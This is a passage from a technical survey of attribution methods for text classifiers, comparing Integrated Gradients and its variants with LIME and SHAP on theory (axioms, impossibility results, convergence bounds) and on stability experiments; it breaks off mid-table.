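Integrated Gradients takes most of its gradients at points between a baseline and the input. For an image, such a point might be a half-dark photograph, which is still a photograph. But a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a baseline usually corresponds to no word, and the classifier was not trained on texts made of such points.

If the interaction term in the example's formula were −0.7ng² instead of −0.7ng, the outputs for all four real texts would stay the same, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But the scores from the empty text would become −0.33 for "not" and −0.07 for "good", so "good" would now count against the review. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every possible text and still receive different scores. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only networks that agree at every point, including the points between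 words.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, try to keep the path close to real words. For each word in the text, the method searches the nearest words in the embedding space for an anchor that lies between the current word and the baseline in as many dimensions as possible. In the other dimensions, it replaces the anchor's value with the current word's value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline. The anchor becomes the next point on the path, and the method repeats the search from there until it has m points. It then sums the gradients along this crooked path.

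On DistilBERT with SST-2, this reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.227. By Sanyal and Ren's count, their method beat existing gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, though not on every measure. On BERT with SST-2, for example, gradient × input had better sufficiency. Their own control also gives some reason to doubt that the careful search is needed. On DistilBERT with IMDB, choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary gave about 90% of the improvement over Integrated Gradients in log-odds, a measure based on the fall in log-probability when the top words are masked.

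Adding steps does not make the sum more accurate in this method, because it makes the path longer by passing through more words. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the existing points on the path, which cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9% in one test, while the log-odds measure became slightly worse.

Enguehard worries that if all the words move along the path at once, each is only partly present, and their combined meaning may have little to do with the original sentence. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time, starting from a baseline that is the full text with only that word replaced by a mask. It repeats this for every word and then rescales the scores.

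Completeness now holds for each word separately, so the scores of a word's dimensions add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Apart from the rescaling and the error of the sum, a word's score is therefore the effect of masking it. One ordinary run of the classifier on the masked text would give that effect exactly, without gradients. If each word is deleted on its own instead of masked, "not" gets −0.80 and "good" gets −0.30, which do not add up to the −0.40 for the whole text.

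Enguehard compared the three methods with both baselines. On SST-2 their comprehensiveness, where higher is better, was as follows:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated Gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
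| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

On all three datasets, the discretized path does better than the straight line with the padding baseline and worse with the mask baseline. The advantage that Sanyal and Ren found therefore seems to depend on their use of padding. Sequential Integrated Gradients did best in seven of the nine combinations with masks. This is not very surprising, since comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words, although several at once.

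The sequential method is slow because it needs a separate path for each word. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics card to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Using fewer steps reduces the computation. On SST-2, ten steps per word took about as much computation as 250 steps of the ordinary method and gave slightly better comprehensiveness (0.373 compared with 0.352). Aghababaei and colleagues found no such gain on BERTAgent, except in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens, and the method took ten times as long on short tweets. On the longer texts, they used 50 steps for the sequential method and 300 for the ordinary one, so the comparison was not quite even.

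Sinha Roy and Kundu modify the discretized method by placing points at equal distances along the straight line and looking for an anchor word near each, which keeps the path close to the line. On DistilBERT with SST-2, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the earlier discretized method and 0.248 for Integrated Gradients. But their own method uses the mask baseline, while their figures for Integrated Gradients match Sanyal and Ren's results with padding. With the mask baseline, Enguehard's ordinary Integrated Gradients reached 0.445 on the same task, and it also scored higher than the new method on the other five combinations of model and dataset that both papers tested. The new path's sums also had median errors of 15 to 31%, well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for.

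### Language models and internal features

Most current language models generate text from left to right and are trained without mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues argue that such models never learn to represent missing information, so zeros and padding are both unlike the inputs they were trained on. Their own model is a diffusion language model, which learns to generate text by filling in masked tokens. They use its mask embedding as the baseline and point out that this embedding replaced words many times during training. Both ends of the path are therefore kinds of input the model was trained on, but the points in between may not be.

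*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests Integrated Gradients on next-token prediction, not classification, using six left-to-right models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers replace the top-scored tokens with zero vectors and measure how much the log-probability of the correct token falls. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than gradient × input in six, about equally well in five and better in one. In that one, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on German–English translation, it beat every other method. The researchers used only 20 points per path, so inaccurate integrals may explain part of the method's poor results. Still, the results give little reason to assume that averaging gradients along a path improves on a single gradient in these models.

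Integrated Gradients can also score inputs other than words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies it to features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The 32,768 features come from one layer and are produced by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from these features, then score how much each feature contributes to a probe's output. A linear probe doesn't require an integral, because its gradient is the same everywhere. For a probe with a hidden layer, they use 50 integration steps and 116 features.

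They then changed the features directly and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved. For the probe with a hidden layer, the size of a feature's score correlated at 0.28 with the size of its measured effect, and the sign of the score was not significantly related to the direction of the effect. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and a Shapley-based method agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was not good evidence that any of them was faithful to GPT-2. However, the scores explain the probe and the interventions test GPT-2, so even scores that are perfectly faithful to the probe would do badly in this comparison if the probe uses features that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word.

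## What mathematical analysis proves about the two methods

Experiments such as the one on GPT-2 are hard to interpret. Proofs avoid this problem but hold only under their assumptions. One proof shows that LIME's scores make sense for some simple classifiers. Integrated Gradients has more proven properties, but the original argument that no other method has them was wrong, and two of these properties limit what we can learn from its scores.

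### The limit of LIME's scores

Mardaoui and Garreau analyse the default LIME package for text, leaving out word selection and the small ridge penalty. The classifier in their analysis receives a TF-IDF vector, which has one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number is larger if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection, and word order does not affect it.

The limit that LIME's scores approach as it makes more copies depends only on the classifier, the text and the settings. The exact formula for this limit is long, but it becomes much simpler for a text with many distinct words and a kernel so wide that all copies have equal weight. The score of word j is then about

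3 × (E[f | j present] − average over the other words k of E[f | k present]),

where E[f | j present] is the classifier's average output over the copies that still contain word j. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over the copies that contain "good". Over the copies that contain some other given word it is about 2/3, because a copy that has kept one word has usually kept many. The score for "good" is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the other words get roughly 0. The full formula gives exactly 1 and 0.

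The limiting scores are also linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its limiting LIME scores are the averages of the trees' scores. Linearity helps much less with a single BERT classifier, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and the classifier's output is not a simple sum of the layers' outputs.

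Mardaoui and Garreau work out the LIME scores for decision trees that test whether certain words are present. One example outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long text and a wide kernel, their formulas imply that if a classifier requires p words to appear together, each scores about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) more than an irrelevant word. This difference is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two and 0.3 for each of three. By linearity, "food" gets about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

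These scores are sensible. If the review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so a method that deleted single words would give all three a score of zero. But different rules can produce the same scores. A classifier that added 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words would get these scores too, even though it would give a very different output for a review with only "about" and "everything".

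For a linear classifier, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's classifier weight and its TF-IDF value. The factor is greater than 1 because the package rescales each TF-IDF vector to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The factor is about the same for every word, so the ranking is correct. The proof assumes an infinitely wide kernel and no dominant word, but its predictions closely matched 100 runs with the default kernel on a text of 29 distinct words.

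### How many copies are enough

The proof of convergence comes with a number of copies that is large enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Up to a constant, and for a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is

d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²,

where d is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width, ε is the acceptable error and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is exp(160), or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a review with 35 distinct words, d⁹ adds a factor of about 8 × 10¹³. The package makes 5,000 copies.

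This bound gives a number of copies that guarantees accuracy, but fewer may also be enough. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies on a review of 35 distinct words, using the "food" tree, and the scores agreed well with the predicted limits. The bound must therefore be extremely loose in such cases. They mention that some quantities in the proof could be estimated more sharply, but they did not pursue this. A user can't determine from the theorem whether 5,000 copies are enough for a particular text and classifier.

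Using more copies also doesn't help the user choose a kernel width, because the scores LIME converges to depend on the width. Even with unlimited computing power, the sign of a score like the one for "came" would still depend on the width the user chose. A narrower kernel stays closer to the original text but weakens the guarantee, whose exponential factor rises from about 22,000 at a width of 1 to exp(1000) at 0.1.

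### Whether Integrated Gradients is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy axioms such as completeness and linearity. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to the claim about the straight line in 2021, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn published counterexamples to the claim about path methods in 2022. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later explained why both claims fail. Symmetry restricts two features only when their values equal each other in the input and also in the baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and any other path in the rest. Two numbers in a text's embeddings will rarely be exactly equal, so the axiom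 places almost no restriction on the attribution scores for a text classifier.

A weaker form of the claim about path methods holds if one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity, is added. This axiom requires that no feature gets a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths move each feature only towards its actual value. The result extends to networks with ReLU under some technical conditions.

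Both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values belong to this family. Integrated Gradients uses one straight path, while the Shapley values average over all the paths that change one feature at a time. This is why they give different scores for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 1 | 0 |
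| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two stepwise paths (Shapley values) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On a stepwise path, the output stays at 0 until the second input begins to rise, so that input gets all the credit. Both methods satisfy all four axioms.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need stronger requirements to single out Integrated Gradients. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and also keeps its scores the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The requirement about units forces the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline, which rules out the counterexamples.

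Another of their results drops the restriction to path methods and adds an axiom called proportionality. It requires each score to be proportional to the input's value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), where the output is 64, Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, in the same 1:3 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45. The axiom comes from cost and profit sharing, where the inputs might be dollars each investor contributed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it seems more natural there than in machine learning. The numbers in a word embedding have no common unit like the dollar, so it is hard to see why a text classifier's scores should satisfy the axiom.

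A third result compares gradients instead of using proportionality. If one model's output never rises faster with a given feature than another model's output rises with some other feature, the first feature's score per unit of change must not exceed the second's. The fourth result starts from products of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values give each input half of this function's output, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the uneven division fairer because x₁ is a factor a hundred times.

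This rule also explains the scores for "not good". The term −0.7ng contains each word once, so Integrated Gradients divides it equally, as the Shapley values do. In the alternative formula with −0.7ng², Integrated Gradients assigns two thirds of the term to "good", which makes that word's score negative. The Shapley values are the same for both formulas because they depend only on the outputs for the four real texts. This is an argument for the Shapley values for someone who cares only about real texts.

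The repaired theorems give anyone who accepts their axioms a sound reason to use Integrated Gradients. They don't show that every reasonable person should accept those axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method with completeness and linearity can be no better than random guessing at answering some common questions about a model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and people usually count them as advantages. Under the paper's definition of linearity, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score must be the score it would get from its own function alone.

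They imagine a user who sees the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature changes slightly, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user may apply any decision rule to the scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem states that for every rule,

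specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption if the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

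A model with one feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let the actual value be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Two possible models, with straight lines between the points, are:

| Feature value | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 (actual value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
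| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By completeness, the score must be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both cases, so the user cannot tell from the score which model it came from. Changing only the model's output at the baseline would also change the score, even though the model behaved the same near the actual value. For more features, Bilodeau and colleagues build the model as a sum of such functions and use linearity to repeat the argument for each one.

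The theorem applies to two practical tasks. In recourse, a user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as a credit score, would lead to a better decision. In the search for spurious features, a user wants to know whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. For small enough changes, the ordinary gradient, a simpler method, correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, which Integrated Gradients is not guaranteed to do.

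The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks might still be regular enough for the scores to work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the data was text, and their version of LIME added random noise to continuous features instead of deleting words.

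Their attempt to prove that the scores also fail on average is less convincing. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the signs of the score and the gradient at x = 1 disagree at least a quarter of the time if the baseline meets a certain condition. But the calculation omits the baseline's mean, so it is correct only if that mean is zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.87, which meets the condition, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The main theorem does not depend on this calculation.

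### What the theorem means for text

The theorem does not apply to LIME because LIME is not complete. In the two-word example, the package's scores add up to about −0.22 instead of −0.40. Falling outside the theorem does not guarantee that LIME works. LIME uses the classifier's output only for copies with words missing, so two classifiers that agree on all those copies have the same limiting scores, even if replacing "good" with "decent" raises one classifier's output and lowers the other's. Kernel SHAP is similar to LIME, but the Shapley values it estimates are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them.

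For Integrated Gradients on text, the continuous features are the numbers in the embeddings. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee about how the output responds to a small change in a word's embedding. Readers are more likely to ask how the output would change without the word. If the baseline represents the word's absence, removing the word means moving its embedding all the way to the baseline, and the theorem's assumption about the baseline no longer holds. For a one-word text with such a baseline, completeness makes the word's score equal to the effect of deleting it.

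This guarantee already fails with two words. Integrated Gradients gives "good" a score of +0.05 in "not good", but deleting "good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem applies more closely to replacing a word than to deleting one, since a score measured against a mask may not show how the classifier would react to a synonym. Bilodeau and colleagues think their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but they do not work out the extension.

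### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try n random values near the actual one and check whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. Suppose the values lie within a distance δ and the output can't change faster than L per unit. This test never reports an effect where there is none, and it detects a real one with probability at least

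1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%. The user also needs to know L, which is difficult for a large network. Many questions about text need far fewer queries. For example, one additional run of the classifier is enough to find the effect of deleting "good" from a particular review.

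Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can learn from the resulting scores. A later paper by Sarpong and Commey misdescribes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the paper offers only negative results without a clear way forward, which overlooks the proposal to query the model. Its stronger point is that single-feature scores can fail even without rich models, on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

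In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its prediction for one input, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. A gradient is not informative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function, but it becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small.

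They conclude that explanations of single predictions give no tangible information about complex black-box models unless the developer also vouches for some property of the model, such as its smoothness, or for the explanation's validity in a whole region. This conclusion is broad, given that the results are on tabular data. They analyse the gradient at the input and say that many of their negative results extend to anything a user could derive from it. Neither Integrated Gradients nor LIME for text can be derived from that gradient alone, because Integrated Gradients also depends on gradients elsewhere on its path and LIME uses deletions.

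### Both methods as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME and Integrated Gradients, despite their different algorithms, both fit a linear model to the original model over a set of altered inputs. They differ in which altered inputs they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in the loss function, which determines what the linear model has to match.

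| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Copies with features removed, with more weight on those near the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Copies with features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | The input multiplied by every number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input multiplied by numbers just below 1 | Gradients |

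This explains why the methods can disagree about the same prediction even when the software has no errors. It also fits with the impossibility theorem, because Integrated Gradients approximates the model along the whole line from the baseline, and inputs close to the original make up only a small part of that line.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, then in some other neighbourhood its largest error is at least as big as the distance between the model and its best linear approximation over all inputs. For example, one of the surrogates for "not good" matches three texts perfectly but predicts a probability of 1.2 for the empty one. The theorem shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of inputs that no user cares about.

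They suggest choosing a method by checking whether it can recover the model exactly when the model is itself simple enough to serve as the explanation. On this basis, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or similar methods for features that are either present or absent. For continuous features, they prefer gradients or a version of Integrated Gradients that doesn't multiply by the input. They consider none of the eight methods they studied suitable for discrete features with several possible values.

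Text fits more than one of these descriptions. Whether a word is present is a yes-or-no feature, which favours LIME, but the choice of a word from a vocabulary is a discrete feature with thousands of values. A method that can measure the effect of a word's presence may therefore be unable to measure the effect of using that word instead of another.

Han and colleagues also criticize the LIME implementations they know of for not checking the surrogate on altered copies held back from fitting, although machine-learning researchers normally check fitted models this way. The surrogate can fit a small sample of copies well and predict others badly, and holding some copies back would be an easy way to detect this.

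Their experiments used two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home-equity credit. The researchers altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. Which methods did best depended on how they altered the features. When they replaced features with zero, the best methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and occlusion, which removes features one at a time. When they added random noise instead, the best were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

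## Whether the scores stay the same when they should

To check stability, a researcher changes something that should not affect an explanation and measures how far the scores move, which doesn't require knowing the correct scores. Researchers have varied LIME's random seed, the wording of the text, the training run that produced the classifier, and the scoring method. They mostly compare the highest-ranked words, which are also what users look at. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them described the set of top features as the most critical information in an explanation.

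### Running LIME again

LIME's random sampling makes its scores vary from run to run. Integrated Gradients involves no randomness, so it gives the same scores whenever the text, model, baseline and number of steps are the same.

Sampling noise matters most for words with similar scores. Suppose two words would score 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited copies, and each score has a standard error of 0.01 in a single run. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, about 24% of runs will rank the two words in the wrong order. Using four times as many copies would halve the standard error and reduce this to about 8%. A word with a score of 0.20 would almost never rank below either word, even with the smaller sample.

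Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers. They used IMDB film reviews (230 tokens on average), symptom descriptions with 21 possible diagnoses (29 tokens), and short sentences from a gender-bias dataset (11 tokens). In a preliminary analysis, they explained the same texts with 1,000 to 7,000 copies and compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 71.5% for the reviews, 84% for the symptoms and 82% for the short sentences. For the reviews, when there were fewer than about 4,000 copies, small changes in that number made a large difference.

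Those figures compare runs of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. The paper's later experiments include reruns at the same size, with 4,500 copies for a review, 2,500 for a symptom description and 1,500 for a short sentence. On average, 83% of a review's top five words stayed in the top five after a rerun.

Burger and colleagues conclude that LIME is inherently unstable, but they leave the cause open. Sampling noise is the obvious candidate, since Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the original package's scores converge as the number of copies grows. Burger and colleagues used a different implementation, TextExplainer from the ELI5 library, so their percentages may not apply exactly to the original package. They also criticise earlier work for using only 500 copies, which they say greatly overstates LIME's instability. By the same reasoning, users who keep Interpreto's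 default of 100 copies should expect much more variation than Burger and colleagues' percentages suggest.

The simplest remedy is to run LIME several times, average the scores and report how much they varied. S-LIME, a published variant, uses a statistical test to check whether it has enough copies to choose the next feature reliably, and draws more if it does not. Another variant, BayLIME, fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which combines the copies with prior information about the scores, for example from another explanation method. A strong prior makes the scores more repeatable by giving less weight to what the classifier did on the copies, so BayLIME can be consistently wrong if the prior is wrong. S-LIME avoids this risk but needs more runs of the classifier.

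### Rewording the text

A reader would also expect similar explanations for two texts that mean the same thing. Burger and colleagues wrote a program, XAIFooler, that searches for exceptions. It replaces words with near-synonyms and keeps any replacement that makes LIME's explanation less like the original. It changes only a small share of the words, leaves the top-ranked words alone and rejects any replacement that changes the predicted class.

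The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers. The random rewordings also use similar words, but without any search for the most damaging ones.

| Texts | Top words compared | Plain rerun | Random rewording | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Short sentences | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

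On the two longer kinds of text, random rewording changed LIME's explanations little more than rerunning LIME on the same text did, so most of the change a user would see after an ordinary rewording is probably sampling noise. XAIFooler caused a further drop in similarity of about ten percentage points, which shows that a deliberate search can find rewordings that change the explanation more. Part of that drop may also be noise, because XAIFooler compares many noisy explanations and keeps the most different ones.

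The rewording sometimes made the texts less natural. To judge this, Burger and colleagues measured how hard the texts were for the language model GPT-2 Large to predict. The reworded reviews were about twice as hard to predict as the originals, and the reworded symptom descriptions almost four times as hard. In one of the better examples, the program changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description of a rash. The word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of words, although the diagnosis stayed the same.

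Another example, from a set of tweets, has a simpler explanation. The program changed "think" to "thinking", a word that the tweet already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. If LIME deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, deleting "thinking" now removes two words instead of one, so we would expect its score to change.

The experiment also doesn't show whether LIME or the classifier caused the change in the explanation. Burger and colleagues required the predicted class to stay the same, but a classifier can give two texts the same label and still respond differently when words are removed from them. If BERT responds differently to "becomes" and "gets", a faithful explanation has to show that. One could separate the two causes by deleting the same words from both versions and comparing the changes in probability.

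### Giving the model random weights

The scores should change when a trained model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers, where an explanation is a map of important pixels. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers and could do no better than chance on new images.

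Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps for trained and random weights.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone who looked only at the highlighted pixels could have mistaken the explanation of a randomised network for that of a trained one.

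This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so the shape of a bright object on a dark background remains visible in the scores. In text, the gradient is multiplied by the difference between a token's embedding and the baseline's. A token whose embedding is far from the baseline could therefore tend to get a large score, positive or negative, from many different networks.

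*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation, too, passed the paper's modified tests, which use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label.

### Retraining the model

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, adapted the idea to text. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies. For each of the 16 pairs of model and dataset, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the classification head. The head is the small set of layers that turns the encoder's output into class probabilities. The two gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the texts. A third version combined the first classifier's encoder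 with an untrained head.

They then took the top quarter of the tokens from each explanation and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists would score about 14%. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained head and untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
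| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The 56% for Integrated Gradients means the two lists shared roughly 72% of their tokens. Individual results ranged from 35% for RoBERTa on the headlines to 82% for DistilBERT on IMDB. In an example from Zafar and colleagues, scored with plain gradients, both classifiers judged a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive. The top tokens included "substance" and "coloring" for one classifier and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were in both lists.

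The result in the second column is less damaging to the gradient methods than it looks. The "untrained" model kept the trained model's encoder and differed only in its untrained head, so it still processed the words the same way up to the last few layers. Zafar and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its vector of gradient-based scores instead of by their sum. Using the length discards the sign, which Adebayo and colleagues had found was the part of Integrated Gradients that changed when the weights were randomized. Signed scores might have separated the trained and untrained heads much better.

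Kernel SHAP was the only method with a large gap between the columns. It gave one strange result on IMDB with RoBERTa, where its lists for the trained and untrained heads overlapped by 85%, compared with 50% for the two trained classifiers. That untrained model almost never changed its prediction when tokens were removed, so there was little for any method to explain. The experiment did not include LIME.

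Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may explain some of the differences between the trained classifiers. A favourable review often contains several words of praise, and two classifiers can reach the same label by relying on different ones. *More Than Words* (2021) tried scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP, this made retrained classifiers agree better in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in one comparison they had the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of the texts. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a text has fewer sentences than tokens. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random choices would match once in 28 times, while with 200 tokens a match by chance would be practically impossible. For Integrated Gradients, sentence scores usually helped in the retraining test but not in the comparison with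 an untrained model.

Differences can also arise before anyone trains the classifier. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models pretrained from different random weights. Its proposed method, ALTI, gave more similar scores across the ten models than gradient-based methods did. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is one only if the ten models work in the same way.

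People also give different reasons for the same judgment. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared this variation with the variation between classifiers' explanations. They trained 100 classifiers from CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million parameters, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The classifiers differed only in their random seed. The researchers then generated explanations for the classifiers' predictions on ten short texts, and asked 42 people to classify the same texts and highlight the words that decided their answers. All 100 classifiers agreed on the label for eight of the ten texts.

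Agreement was measured as the correlation between each explanation and the average of all the others in its group. People agreed with one another more than the classifiers did on the single most important word. When every word counted, the classifiers agreed more than the people, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. The two groups also favoured different words. In one opinion piece, people marked verbs such as "mock" and "retaliate", while the classifiers' scores were highest for connectives such as "however" and "because".

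Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, so their numbers do not transfer directly to LIME or Integrated Gradients. Because the method has no random step, the variation must come from differences between the networks. However, the method lacks implementation invariance, so some of the variation may not reflect any difference in the networks' behaviour. The comparison probably overstates how much people agree, because the researchers drew the ten texts from those that all of the first 26 annotators had put in the same class. Sorting the classifiers' scores into the four levels available to the annotators brought the two groups closer together.

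### Using a different method

The choice between LIME and Integrated Gradients would matter little if they usually picked the same words. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared them in *Order in the Court* on a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and on DistilBERT. They ranked all the tokens in 500 texts from each of five datasets and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of tokens the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

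| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of reviews | 0.65 | 0.11 |
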